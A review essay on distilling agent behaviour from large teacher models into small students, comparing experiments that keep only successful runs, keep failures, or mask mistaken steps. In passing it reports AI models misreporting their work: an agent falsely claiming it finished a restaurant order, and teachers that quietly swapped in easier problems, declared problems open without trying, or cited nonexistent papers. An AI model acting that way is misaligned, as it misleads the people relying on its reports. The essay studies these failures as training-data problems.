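In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) trained students of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, most of which could not act as agents beforehand. When prompted to use tools, all but the largest often wrote code that was wrong or that software could not parse. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could search Wikipedia and run short programs. It made one attempt at each of 3,000 questions, including 1,000 that required combining facts from Wikipedia and 2,000 mathematics problems. The researchers discarded the runs with wrong answers and fine-tuned the students on the rest.

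They compared these agents with students trained only on the teacher's written reasoning. Averaged over eight test sets, the 0.5B agent matched the 1.5B reasoning-only student, the 1.5B agent matched the 3B one, and the 3B agent beat the 7B one. The 7B agent beat the 32B model when that model reasoned without tools. Some of the gain comes from a step at test time, in which the agent proposes eight actions, drops those that cause errors, and takes the one whose result is most common among the rest.

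Kang and colleagues filtered out wrong runs for both the agents and the reasoning-only students, so their comparison measures the value of tools and actions with the filter held constant. The filter may still have given the two groups different training sets. On the test questions, the teacher correctly answered 56.4% of the main factual set and 69.2% of the main mathematics set with tools, and 36.8% and 79.2% when it only reasoned. If its accuracy was the same on the training questions, the filter kept about 1,950 of the 3,000 runs for each group. But about 560 of the agents' examples would have been factual questions, against about 370 for the reasoning-only students. Part of the agents' advantage on factual questions could come from training on more of them.

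*Learning to Act with Task Progress* (Gan, 2026) used an even smaller data set for household tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent might have to heat a cup and put it on a table. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained only on successful runs by the teacher, DeepSeek-v4-pro. The student completed 72.4% of 134 unseen tasks after training on 404 runs, and 76.9% after training on 808. The teacher completed 88.1%.

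These students learned to copy the teacher's actions without its reasoning. They also had help when acting. The environment listed the actions it would accept, and the software carried out the one to which the student gave the highest probability. Gan trained other students on the reasoning as well, and the results, averaged over three training runs, differ greatly:

| What the student copies, and how it acts | 98 runs | 200 runs | 404 runs | 808 runs |
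|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions, writing freely | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning and actions, choosing from the list | 1.5% | 30.8% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| Actions only, choosing from the list | 42.5% | 48.0% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| Actions and a label for the stage of the task, choosing from the list | 48.0% | 67.7% | 72.4% | 76.9% |

All the students in a column learned from the same successful runs, but at 404 runs their success rates range from 5.0% to 72.4%. The students that copied reasoning had to learn thousands of tokens of the teacher's prose, and the action was only a small part of it. When they wrote freely, they often produced commands that the software could not parse. This fits the earlier calculation that most of the training goes into learning how the teacher writes. For a student this small, leaving out some of that writing can matter far more than improving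 the filter.

The result depends on the list of allowed actions, which coding and web agents usually don't have. Training on more successes also may not fix the students' tendency to repeat the same action. When trained on 200 runs, the actions-only student failed 209 times, and 88 of those failures included at least five identical actions in a row. The teacher's successes probably contain few such loops to learn from.

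### Fifty successes for every task

An average pass rate can hide tasks on which the student never succeeds. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with robots. The student is $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. The teacher, in a loose sense of the word, is a scripted controller that can read the exact position of every object from the simulator. When the controller fails, GPT-5.5 reads the log and images of the attempt and revises the script. The researchers keep only the runs that pass the simulator's success check.

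The researchers tested the student on 57 altered versions of tasks it had learned earlier, with objects moved or goals changed. It failed all 50 trials on 27 of them. Its true pass rate on those tasks may not be zero, because a student that succeeds 2% of the time would fail 50 trials in a row about 36% of the time. The researchers then compared reinforcement learning alone with a warm start followed by the same amount of reinforcement learning. Both used PPO, a standard algorithm, with a pass/fail reward.

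| Average success | Objects moved | Goals changed |
|---|---|---|
| Student before adaptation | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.9% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successes | 56.2% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 97.8% | 97.1% |

Reinforcement learning alone produced successes on 10 of the 27 tasks, left the other 17 at zero, and reduced three tasks outside this group to zero. Fine-tuning produced at least one success on every task before reinforcement learning began. This made the fine-tuned student the better starting point, even though it had a lower average on the tasks with changed goals than the student trained with reinforcement learning alone.

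The quality of the warm start made little difference to the final results. Tasks with moved objects that began reinforcement learning below 50% success finished at 97.0% on average, and those that began at 50% or more finished at 98.4%. Kingetsu and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for at least one successful run on every task and let reinforcement learning raise the average success rate. They caution that the tasks that start at zero may also be harder, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of that first success.

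Their data collection suits this aim because the teacher keeps trying each task until it has 50 successes, so easy tasks don't dominate the data. This depends on GPT-5.5's revisions. With only the original scripts, 12 of the 57 tasks had no successful run after 25 attempts each.

On one set of ten tasks with changed goals, the fine-tuning used as a warm start lowered the student's success rate on five, in one case from 92% to 20%. Reinforcement learning then brought all five back to within 10 points of their original rates.

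In a separate test on the original tasks, a student trained on 50 successful synthetic runs per task reached a 56.7% success rate, while the same model trained on 50 successful human demonstrations per task reached 97.7%. The scripted teacher moved more jerkily than people do. When the researchers slowed it to human speeds and collected new runs, the student's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 55.3% to 60.2%, still far below the 97.8% for human data. Every synthetic run had passed the success check, so a run can pass and still be hard to learn from. Reinforcement learning then raised the student's overall average from 56.7% to 96.0%.

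### Warm starts that add little

Other experiments compare reinforcement learning with and without a warm start, with mixed results. They test the warm start as a whole and don't isolate the effect of the success filter.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports that an agent using chemistry tools was slow to learn the format for tool calls when reinforcement learning started from an untrained model, and that the warm start helped at least as much as reinforcement learning on its own. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), by contrast, search agents reached about the same final accuracy with or without a warm start. However, training occasionally collapsed and the model wrote garbled commands, but only in runs without a warm start.

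A warm start can also hurt performance. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that GRPO worked better without one for agents that use tools while talking to simulated users. The paper suggests that the warm start narrows what the agent tries, and that GRPO, which gives every turn of a dialogue the same credit, then reinforces repeated tool calls.

The length of the example runs also seems to matter. *ASTER* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with different warm starts and with none. Warm starts on mostly short runs, many with only one or two tool calls, gave no advantage over reinforcement learning without one. The model could already reason at length, so it may have had successes of its own to build on. *InfoAgent* (2025) reports that search agents trained on runs with fewer than ten tool calls made too few calls on complex questions. A developer who keeps every successful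 run may end up with mostly short ones, because easy tasks tend to need fewer steps and to succeed more often. Setting a target for long runs could help prevent this.

The opposite failure occurs when a model can get its reward without the behaviour that the developer wants. In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025), an agent that answered questions about images used its tools less and less when trained with reinforcement learning alone, probably because it could solve many of the problems without them. The researchers therefore trained the agent before reinforcement learning on runs by GPT-4.1, which they had prompted to use tools more often, and removed the runs that contained errors.

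### What developers keep

The share of runs that survives the filter varies widely. *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains agents to carry out statistical tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 4,611 analyses for it, and the filter kept 3,851, or 83.5%. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks in each of three harnesses (the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions) and kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test. That is about 26% if Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each harness.

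A high share can reflect an easy task, a capable teacher or a lenient check. In *Fisher-R1*, the main conclusion is either to reject the hypothesis or not, so a guess would often pass. The developers therefore also checked the numerical evidence. If a run reports a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, the p-value must be within a factor of ten of the correct one and on the same side of the significance threshold.

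Some pipelines select runs only by their final answer. *VSearcher* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to produce runs for an agent that searches the web with text and images, ended any run that broke the required format, and kept the 1,301 whose answers a judge model accepted. *EHR-Complex* (2026) trained students of 14 and 32 billion parameters to query medical records, using 6,000 Kimi-K2.5 runs whose answers exactly matched the reference. Those runs average 20.9 messages and include queries that the teacher had to refine, so the training data included some corrections. The 14B student's training loss fell from 0.311 to 0.089, so it learned to predict the teacher's text, but training loss doesn't measure how many new questions it could answer.

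Other pipelines also check how the model reached the answer. *OffSeeker* (2026) kept 33,000 research runs after checking for tool errors, valid format, a correct answer and, with a judge model, overall quality. In *OneSearch-VL* (2026), runs by Seed 2.0 Pro that reached a correct answer also had to pass another judge, which required at least one useful tool call, reasoning consistent with the tool results, and no pointless repetition. This should filter out runs in which the teacher answered from memory. Such runs are bad examples for a small student, which is unlikely to know the same facts and would learn to guess instead of searching.

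Some similar pipelines do not filter for success. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues used a 405B Llama model to prepare an 8B student for GRPO. The student's job was to split sentences into claims that can be checked separately, and the researchers removed only malformed outputs. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a warm start for a 1.7B student on 200,000 mathematics answers from a 4B teacher. The filter removed answers that were cut off or repetitive, but wrong answers could stay. Neither student's results are therefore evidence about training on successes alone. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) does filter for correct answers, but its models learn from their own runs.

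### Developers' own reports

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known early case. As Verma outlines it, DeepSeek began with a small warm start on curated reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the best outputs of the resulting model, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems from which DeepSeek had removed wrong answers, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek also trained six smaller open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on these samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The filtered reasoning was therefore close to self-sampled data for R1 and teacher data for the small models.

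Verma describes a similar order for Qwen3, which had a warm start on long reasoning before reinforcement learning. Developers have since added other kinds of training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) emphasises multi-step, multi-turn tasks in its fine-tuning data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to prepare the student for on-policy distillation, in which the student makes the attempts and specialised teachers supply the training signal. A teacher's successful runs can start this process, but the student later learns from situations it has reached itself. Neither description establishes that NVIDIA removed failed runs from the fine-tuning data, so they show where a warm start fits in a large pipeline but little about filtering.

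*Motif 3* (2026) departs more explicitly from training only on successful runs. Its developers trained a preliminary model to find the decisions in failed runs that were likely to cause trouble. They generated related cases, obtained corrected actions for them, and mixed these with complete runs. They then trained the final student on the whole collection, starting again from the pretrained model.

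Such reports make it hard to tell how much the success filter contributed, because a new model usually comes with new tasks, a different teacher and a different filter, all of which affect its score. The smaller studies control more of these factors, but their main comparisons don't isolate the filter's effect either. Kang and colleagues filtered the data for both kinds of student, Gan changed the number of successful runs and what the students copied from them, and Kingetsu and colleagues' control had no teacher runs for the new tasks. To measure the filter's effect, a developer has to train the same student on the same teacher's runs with the failures left in. *CLI-Universe* (2026) did so with a 32-billion-parameter student that works in a computer terminal. The student scored 33.4 on a standard test after training on about 6,000 successful runs and 28.2 after training on all 10,000 runs.

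## Experiments that switch the success filter on and off

Training one student on all of a teacher's runs and another on only the successful ones shows whether a developer should discard the failures from an existing pool. It doesn't show whether a successful run is better training data than a failed one, because the second student also trains on fewer examples. Testing that requires giving both students the same number of examples. Published experiments use both designs, and several vary something other than success.

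### Successes against the full pool

*CLI-Universe* found one of the largest gaps. Its student, Qwen3-32B, scored 3.4 before training, 33.4 after training on 6,000 successful runs, and 28.2 after training on all 10,000 runs. The teacher was Kimi-K2.6, and a run counted as a success if it passed every test. The scores are from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, in fields from system administration to biology. The student did better with 40% less data, so the failed runs appear to have done some harm.

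The scores average four attempts per task and are reported without error margins. If the 356 attempts are independent, the standard error of the 5.2-point gap is at most about 3.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The gap is probably real, but a single comparison isn't enough to determine its size. Most of the improvement came without the filter, since training on unfiltered runs accounted for 24.8 of the 30 points the student gained.

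The quality of the check seems to matter too, since poor tests let bad runs through and reject good ones. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 tasks, the same student scored 26.7 when an agent reviewed the tests for correctness, consistent results and coverage of unusual cases, and 22.8 without that review.

Step repetition was the main cause of 23% of failures for the student trained only on successes, compared with 0–7% for four much stronger models. Gan's household agents had a similar problem after the same kind of training. But *CLI-Universe* does not break down failures by cause for the student trained on all the runs, so the success filter may not be the cause of the repetition.

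*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that do machine-learning research. It compared training on all runs, on all but those that scored far below average, and on only those that beat a baseline program. The strictest filter worked best, and using no filter worked worst. Here too, stricter filtering left less data.

Results from Alibaba's Qwen team are less clear. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt working software projects from old recordings of agents and wrote new tasks for them. Single-workspace tasks involve only one project, while cross-workspace tasks require the agent to change one project using what it learns from another, for example by moving a feature across. The teacher was Qwen3.7-Max and the student was Qwen3.5-27B, which already scored 46.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated version of the same benchmark.

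On single-workspace tasks, the student scored 56.0 after training on all 35,100 runs and 56.4 after training on the 25,400 that passed. On cross-workspace tasks, it scored 53.2 with all 7,100 runs and 55.4 with the 3,500 that passed. Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks.

Their error margins don't support that conclusion very well. Each score is an average over six test runs, with a reported spread of 2.1 to 3.3 points. If the spread is a standard deviation, the single-workspace gap is 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.7, and the cross-workspace gap is 2.2 points with a standard error of 1.4. The claim about harder tasks depends on the difference between these gaps, which is 1.8 points with a standard error of about 2.2. The filter may well help more on harder tasks, but these figures are also compatible with an equal effect on both kinds of task.

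The tie between the full pool and the smaller, filtered subset may hide a difference in the value of each example. In a separate experiment in the paper, a student trained on 17,600 single-workspace runs, apparently also unfiltered, scored 53.2. Linear interpolation between that result and the one for 35,100 runs suggests that a student trained on 25,400 unfiltered runs would score about 54.5, two points less than one trained on the same number of successes. The margins are too wide for this estimate to carry much weight.

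Other choices had much larger effects. When Wu and colleagues trained the student on the old recordings, its average score over two agent harnesses fell from 47.0 to 36.7. When they instead had Qwen3.7-Max attempt the recovered tasks from scratch and trained the student on those runs, the average rose from 47.0 to 52.1. They didn't check either set for success, so the 15-point difference came from changing the source of the runs.

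They also used success checks in longer sessions, in which a simulated user makes one request after another. They kept sessions with at least two successful rounds and removed any failures at the end, but kept failures that the agent later repaired. Such repairs appear in 69.6% of the 3,079 sessions. When they generated the same amount of data without checking each round, the student's main score on a test of successive coding requests was 18.8 instead of 21.0. However, the simulated user had also relied on the checks to decide what to complain about, so the drop may reflect worse feedback during the session as much as worse selection afterwards.

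### Filtering for conduct as well as outcome

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, tested a filter for how the agent worked alongside one for its results. Their agents have a few hours on a GPU to raise a small model's score on a target test, starting from a model that has had no instruction training. The outcome filter keeps a run if the final model measurably improved. The behaviour filter removes runs in which the agent showed bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at the model's mistakes, or leaving a setting wrong so that the trained model never stops writing.

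The teachers were frontier models, and the student was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The benchmark, PostTrainBench-Lite, pairs three small models with four target tests, for a total of 12 settings. A score of 0 means the agent did not improve the small model, and 100 means the trained model matched the official instruction-trained version.

| Runs kept for training | Average score | Settings improved | Settings with a completed training run |
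|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 5.80 | – | – |
| Good outcome | 26.13 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Good behaviour | 30.66 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Both | 53.29 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

No student trained on the unfiltered runs, so the result for the outcome filter alone has no baseline. The second and third filters can still serve as controls for each other. Adding the outcome filter to well-behaved runs raised the score by 22.6 points, and adding the behaviour filter to runs with good outcomes raised it by 27.2. Each filter seems to catch problems that the other misses.

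The size of these gains is uncertain. More than half of the 22.6 points come from one target test, BFCL, which measures how well a model calls functions and accounts for three of the 12 settings. The number of settings that improved rose only from seven to nine. Gao and colleagues don't report error margins or the sizes of the sets that passed only one filter. The set that passed both came from 324 sessions, which they split into 1,240 training examples.

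One drawback of the outcome filter was that it kept few runs on difficult mathematics, because those runs rarely produced a measurable improvement. The final student scored 0 on AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics test in the set. The student trained with the outcome filter alone scored 4.12 there, too low to count as a real exception.

In research mathematics, a success check may be unavailable. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchMath-14K*, collected 14,056 problems from papers and problem lists, 59% of which were still open. They had two teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, write 220,000 attempts. Two judge models read a sample of 1,000 attempts from the training data. One marked 4.3% as correct and the other 3.7%. Of the 994 attempts that both assessed, they both marked only 25 as correct, so even these small shares are doubtful.

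In an early experiment, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original attempts without any filter. The model's outputs degenerated and began to include invented facts. The researchers read 100 of the attempts by hand and found 25 in which the teacher had not tried to solve the problem. In 21 of these, it listed references and declared the problem open. In the other four, it made an unacknowledged switch to an easier or related problem. Many attempts also cited papers that did not exist.

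They therefore filtered for behaviour. A new prompt required the teacher to attempt each problem and mark the steps it could not complete. In a test on 500 problems, the share of non-attempts fell from 22% to 0%, and the share with invented citations fell from 38% to 7%. They then used keyword lists to remove attempts with phrases typical of giving up or making unsupported claims.

Three students of 3 to 7 billion parameters gained an average of 4.0 points across five mathematics benchmarks after training on 77,000 of these mostly wrong attempts. SmolLM3-3B gained 5.1 points and Olmo-3-7B gained 6.4, but Qwen3-4B, the strongest at the start, gained only about half a point and got worse at competition problems. All three improved on graduate- and research-level tests, by an average of 2.1 points.

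Training on Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4, an NVIDIA data set of similar size in tokens, barely changed the same students' average score, even though the judges marked 92.3% and 77.8% of its solutions correct. A high share of correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee a useful data set, but the comparison can't show that correctness is worthless, because the problems and teacher are also different. Son and colleagues did not train a student on the correct attempts alone, which at a rate of 4% would have been only about 3,000 of the 77,000.

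### Results that seem to say correctness doesn't matter

Several projects report that they can do without strict success checks. They vary in how directly they tested the claim.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, replaced tests for coding agents with what they call soft verification. The teacher first makes a change to a software project, following a vague instruction, and writes a description of it. It then starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change. The score is the share of lines in the first version that reappear in the second:

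$$r=\frac{|P_2\cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the lines in the first and second versions. If the first has ten lines and the second contains seven of them, $r$ is 0.7. A run counts as fully verified at $r=1$, partly verified between 0 and 1, and unverified at 0. Shen and colleagues found that the degree of verification had minimal effect on the student at the scales they tested. Their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 54.2% when it could keep a longer history.

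However, $r$ measures agreement between two attempts by the same teacher. Nobody ran tests on the first change, so a run can reach $r=1$ by repeating a bad change, and a sound change written in different lines can score 0. The finding is good evidence that this kind of agreement is a poor guide to which runs are worth training on, but it is weaker evidence about test-based filters. Shen and colleagues do argue that their data is as good as data checked with tests. In their view, a run is valuable because it shows how to read an instruction, find the right place in the code and turn an intention into an edit, which it can do even if the final change is incorrect.

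*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found little or no gain from filtering the teacher's answers for written reasoning. Its successor for agents, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), did not repeat that test. It compared three rules for choosing runs by training Qwen3-8B on sets of 10,000 runs by the teacher GLM-4.7. Keeping runs with at least five turns gave an average of 19.9 over three agent benchmarks, compared with 18.4 for removing runs that hit a time limit and 17.1 for removing runs by subagents. The benefit of longer runs remained when the number of tokens was matched.

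None of these rules depends directly on whether the agent solved the task, although a run that hits a time limit has often failed. Raoof and colleagues then built their final set of 100,000 runs with the length rule and no success filter. Qwen3-32B scored 26.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on this set. The same model scored 33.4 after training on the 6,000 successes from *CLI-Universe*, but those runs came from different tasks and a different teacher. The results from Raoof and colleagues show that a developer can train a capable agent without a success filter, but not whether adding one would have helped.

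A success filter tends to favour short runs, so it can conflict with a rule that favours long ones. In Wu and colleagues' data, cross-workspace runs had a median of 23 turns and passed 49.2% of the time, while single-workspace runs had a median of 14 turns and passed 72.3%.

### Students trained on wrong answers

The most demanding test of the success filter is to reverse it and train only on failures. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) did this for mathematical reasoning. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, answered each problem 16 times, producing 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect attempts. Models trained only on the incorrect attempts achieved most of the improvement seen in models trained on the correct ones. The differences between the two groups were also small on tests of general knowledge, science and programming.

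An unfiltered set would contain both kinds of attempts, so training on it should give results even closer to those from correct attempts, and filtering would add little, unless mixing the two causes problems. The result also fits the theory that most of a student's training goes into learning how the teacher generally writes. An incorrect solution can show how to set out a problem, try an approach and check a step as well as a correct one can. Training on correct attempts still worked somewhat better, and both sets came from a small teacher, so the finding may not carry over to tasks where the student needs to learn new facts or methods.

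*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) ran a similar experiment but varied the correctness of the reasoning, keeping all final answers correct. It trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B on question-answering data. Incorrect reasoning worked best on the CoTemp QA data set, correct reasoning on MARCO QA, and plain fine-tuning on bAbI QA.

A filter on final answers would keep all of those examples, since every answer was right. The experiment therefore tests a stricter filter that also checks the reasoning. This did not consistently improve the students' answers, but training on correct reasoning did help them reason correctly. This matters because their right answers often came with wrong reasoning. On MARCO, 32.7% of outputs combined a correct answer with an incorrect trace, and as few as 2.5% had both right.

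Developers can also keep the number of examples constant by repairing failures instead of deleting them. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) illustrates the options with a rectangle whose sides are 3 and 2. The teacher multiplies the sides and gives the perimeter as 6. A correct-only data set drops this example. One alternative replaces it with a new explanation of the right answer, 10, and another keeps the mistake and adds text identifying and correcting it. Both alternatives keep the problem in the training set, so a difference in size doesn't affect the comparison with the original data. But they also change the text in other ways, because the writer of the new explanation already knows the answer.

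### Why the results differ

The following table puts the experiments side by side. The ± figures are the spread over six test runs.

| Experiment | Teacher and student | Examples | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLI-Universe* | Kimi-K2.6; Qwen3-32B | 10,000 runs or 6,000 successes | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All 28.2; successes 33.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, single-workspace | Qwen3.7-Max; Qwen3.5-27B | 35,100 runs or 25,400 successes | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | All 56.0 ± 3.3; successes 56.4 ± 2.6 |
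| Wu and colleagues, cross-workspace | Qwen3.7-Max; Qwen3.5-27B | 7,100 runs or 3,500 successes | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | All 53.2 ± 2.1; successes 55.4 ± 2.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | Frontier models; Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,240 examples with both filters | PostTrainBench-Lite | Behaviour 30.66; outcome 26.13; both 53.29 |
| Son and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B; three students of 3–7B | 77,000 attempts, about 4% correct | Five mathematics benchmarks | Average rises from 19.8 to 23.8; no correct-only student |
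| Raoof and colleagues | GLM-4.7; Qwen3-8B | 10,000 runs in each set | Three agent benchmarks | Long runs 19.9; no timeouts 18.4; success not tested |
| *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* | Qwen3-4B; students vary | 22,222 correct or 25,778 incorrect | Mathematics and other tests | Incorrect attempts give most of the gain |

Differences in data size explain at most part of the disagreement. In the comparisons with a full pool, the filtered student has less training data, which works against the filter. This can't explain the gain in *CLI-Universe*, though it may explain the near-tie on single-workspace tasks. Matching the sizes would take many more attempts on hard tasks. Wu and colleagues would have needed about 14,400 attempts to collect 7,100 cross-workspace successes at a pass rate of 49.2%.

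The benefit of filtering out failures did not consistently grow with the teacher's failure rate, although it should if failures are harmful. Removing failures gained 0.4 points in the single-workspace runs, where 28% of runs failed, 5.2 points in *CLI-Universe*, where 40% failed, and 2.2 points in the cross-workspace runs, where 51% failed. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, 54% of the attempts were wrong, and correctness made little difference.

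The pass rate may still matter because checks can reject sound runs. In *CLI-Universe*, agent-written tests rejected the official solutions to 9% of sampled benchmark tasks. Suppose a check rejects 10% of sound runs and never accepts an unsound one. Sound runs would then make up 29% of the discarded runs at the single-workspace pass rate, compared with 11% at the cross-workspace rate. When the teacher is better, a larger share of the discarded runs is sound, so the filter can achieve less by removing them.

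Task difficulty fits the agent results reasonably well. *CLI-Universe* selects for hard tasks by keeping only those that one agent failed without a hint and another solved with the hint. It has the largest gain of the comparisons with a full pool. But research mathematics is harder still, and students there improved after training on attempts that were nearly all wrong.

The evidence on student size is poor. The clear gains were in students with 27 to 35 billion parameters, while most of the students that learned from wrong reasoning were much smaller. The larger students were also agents and the smaller ones answered questions, so the effects of size and task type can't be separated. None of these studies trained students of several sizes with the filter both on and off. A student's starting ability could matter as much as its size. Qwen3-32B began at 3.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and had almost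 everything to learn from the runs, whereas Qwen3.5-27B began at 46.2 on the updated version and may have been less likely to copy a bad habit.

The kind of failure seems to explain more than any of these. When a teacher seriously attempts a proof but gets it wrong, the proof still contains pages of ordinary mathematical reasoning. An agent's failed run may instead show the agent looping for a long time or giving up early, and the student learns to do the same. Son and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their student broke down when the training data included non-attempts and invented citations, and later students improved when trained on serious but wrong attempts. Gao and colleagues' results are a partial exception. They had already removed runs with the bad habits they knew of, and filtering by outcome still raised the score by 22.6 points. Either their behaviour filter missed some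 bad habits, or a run's success reveals something about it that inspecting its behaviour doesn't.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by training the same student on equal numbers of successes, well-conducted failures and badly conducted failures, all on the same tasks. None of the studies in the table made that comparison.

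## Experiments with failed runs, error recovery and different teachers

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked Kimi-K3 to place his usual order with a restaurant chain. The agent failed to open the order history at its third step and carried on without it. Forty steps later it wrongly reported that it had finished.

Training only on successes could make a student prone to this kind of failure. Every history in its training data goes on to succeed, so nothing teaches the student to doubt its earlier steps. A weak student also makes mistakes that a strong teacher doesn't, and no example shows it what to do next. In a long run, one unrepaired mistake can spoil everything that follows. On this view, training on more successes won't teach the student to notice and repair its own mistakes.

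The student does see the slips that the teacher repaired, but these are the teacher's mistakes, and they all ended well.

### Keeping failed runs without their mistakes

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, a method from Slinko and colleagues, trains the student on failed runs but leaves their harmful steps out of the loss. A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads each failed run in a single pass, infers the shortest correct solution, and labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful by comparison. Training then multiplies each step's term in the usual fine-tuning loss by a weight, which is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others, including every step of a successful run.

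A step with weight 0 contributes nothing to the loss, but it stays in the context of every later step. Suppose the teacher edits the wrong file at step 4 and undoes the edit at step 7. Training doesn't teach the student to make the bad edit, but it does teach the student to undo one it sees. Slinko and colleagues also considered cutting the run at the first mistake, which would lose the repair, and deleting the mistaken steps, which would create a history that never happened.

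They tested the method with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on runs from the SWE-smith collection. The scores below are the share of issues solved in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over at least seven test runs. The score for failed runs alone combines results from three separately trained students, and the score for masked failed runs alone combines results from two.

| Training runs | Harmful steps that carry no loss | Issues solved |
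|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | None | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | None | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | Those in all runs | 29.4% |
| 5,000 failures | Those in all runs | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes | None | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | Those in failed runs | 32.2% |

The paper reports gains of 2.4% from discarding failed runs and 3.7% from masking their harmful steps, both in percentage points. These gains are relative to a student trained on all 10,000 runs without masking, which already scored 21.5 points higher than the untrained model. Masking gains 1.3 points over ordinary success filtering.

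This small gain is uncertain. Slinko and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, which is about what variation between test runs alone would produce. They also found that two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. When they repeated the training on failures only, masking still helped by about 1.1 points. Masking therefore probably improves failed runs as training data, but it is less certain that adding masked failures to the successes beats using the successes alone.

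The table also compares training on equal-sized sets of successes and failures, which most filter experiments don't do. The model trained on successes scored 2.4 points higher, but training on failures alone still produced about 90% of the improvement over the untrained model. Slinko and colleagues attribute this to what a strong teacher does well even when it fails, such as reading files and using its tools. In 20 failed runs that they labelled by hand, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes.

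The critic is cheap, at $660 for 5,000 runs, but inaccurate. It missed most of the steps that the researchers had marked as harmful, and they had not marked about 40% of the steps it flagged. These errors may explain why masking steps in successful runs as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. A detour that looks harmful compared with an imagined shortest solution may have helped the teacher succeed.

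*SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a simpler signal. It searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the steps that caused them, except for errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, which a careful agent may trigger on purpose. It reports a gain of more than two points, even though the masked steps come from runs already selected for quality. An error message is probably a more reliable sign of a mistake than the critic's judgment. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already used this kind of masking on badly formatted commands in a model's own successful runs.

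None of these scores measures recovery directly. A masked student may solve more issues either because it has learned to repair mistakes or because it copies fewer of them.

### Four teachers on the same tasks

Successful runs also differ in how the teacher worked. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers on tasks that all of them had solved. Its pipeline, Terminal-Lego, turns questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks for an agent that types commands. Claude Opus 4.6 writes each task's instruction, starting files, reference solution and tests. The pipeline keeps a task only if the reference solution passes the tests in a fresh container.

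All four teachers worked in the same harness. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on about 8,100 successful runs from each teacher, all on the same set of tasks. The scores are from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Qwen3-8B scored 2.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 3.4% before this training.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
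| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

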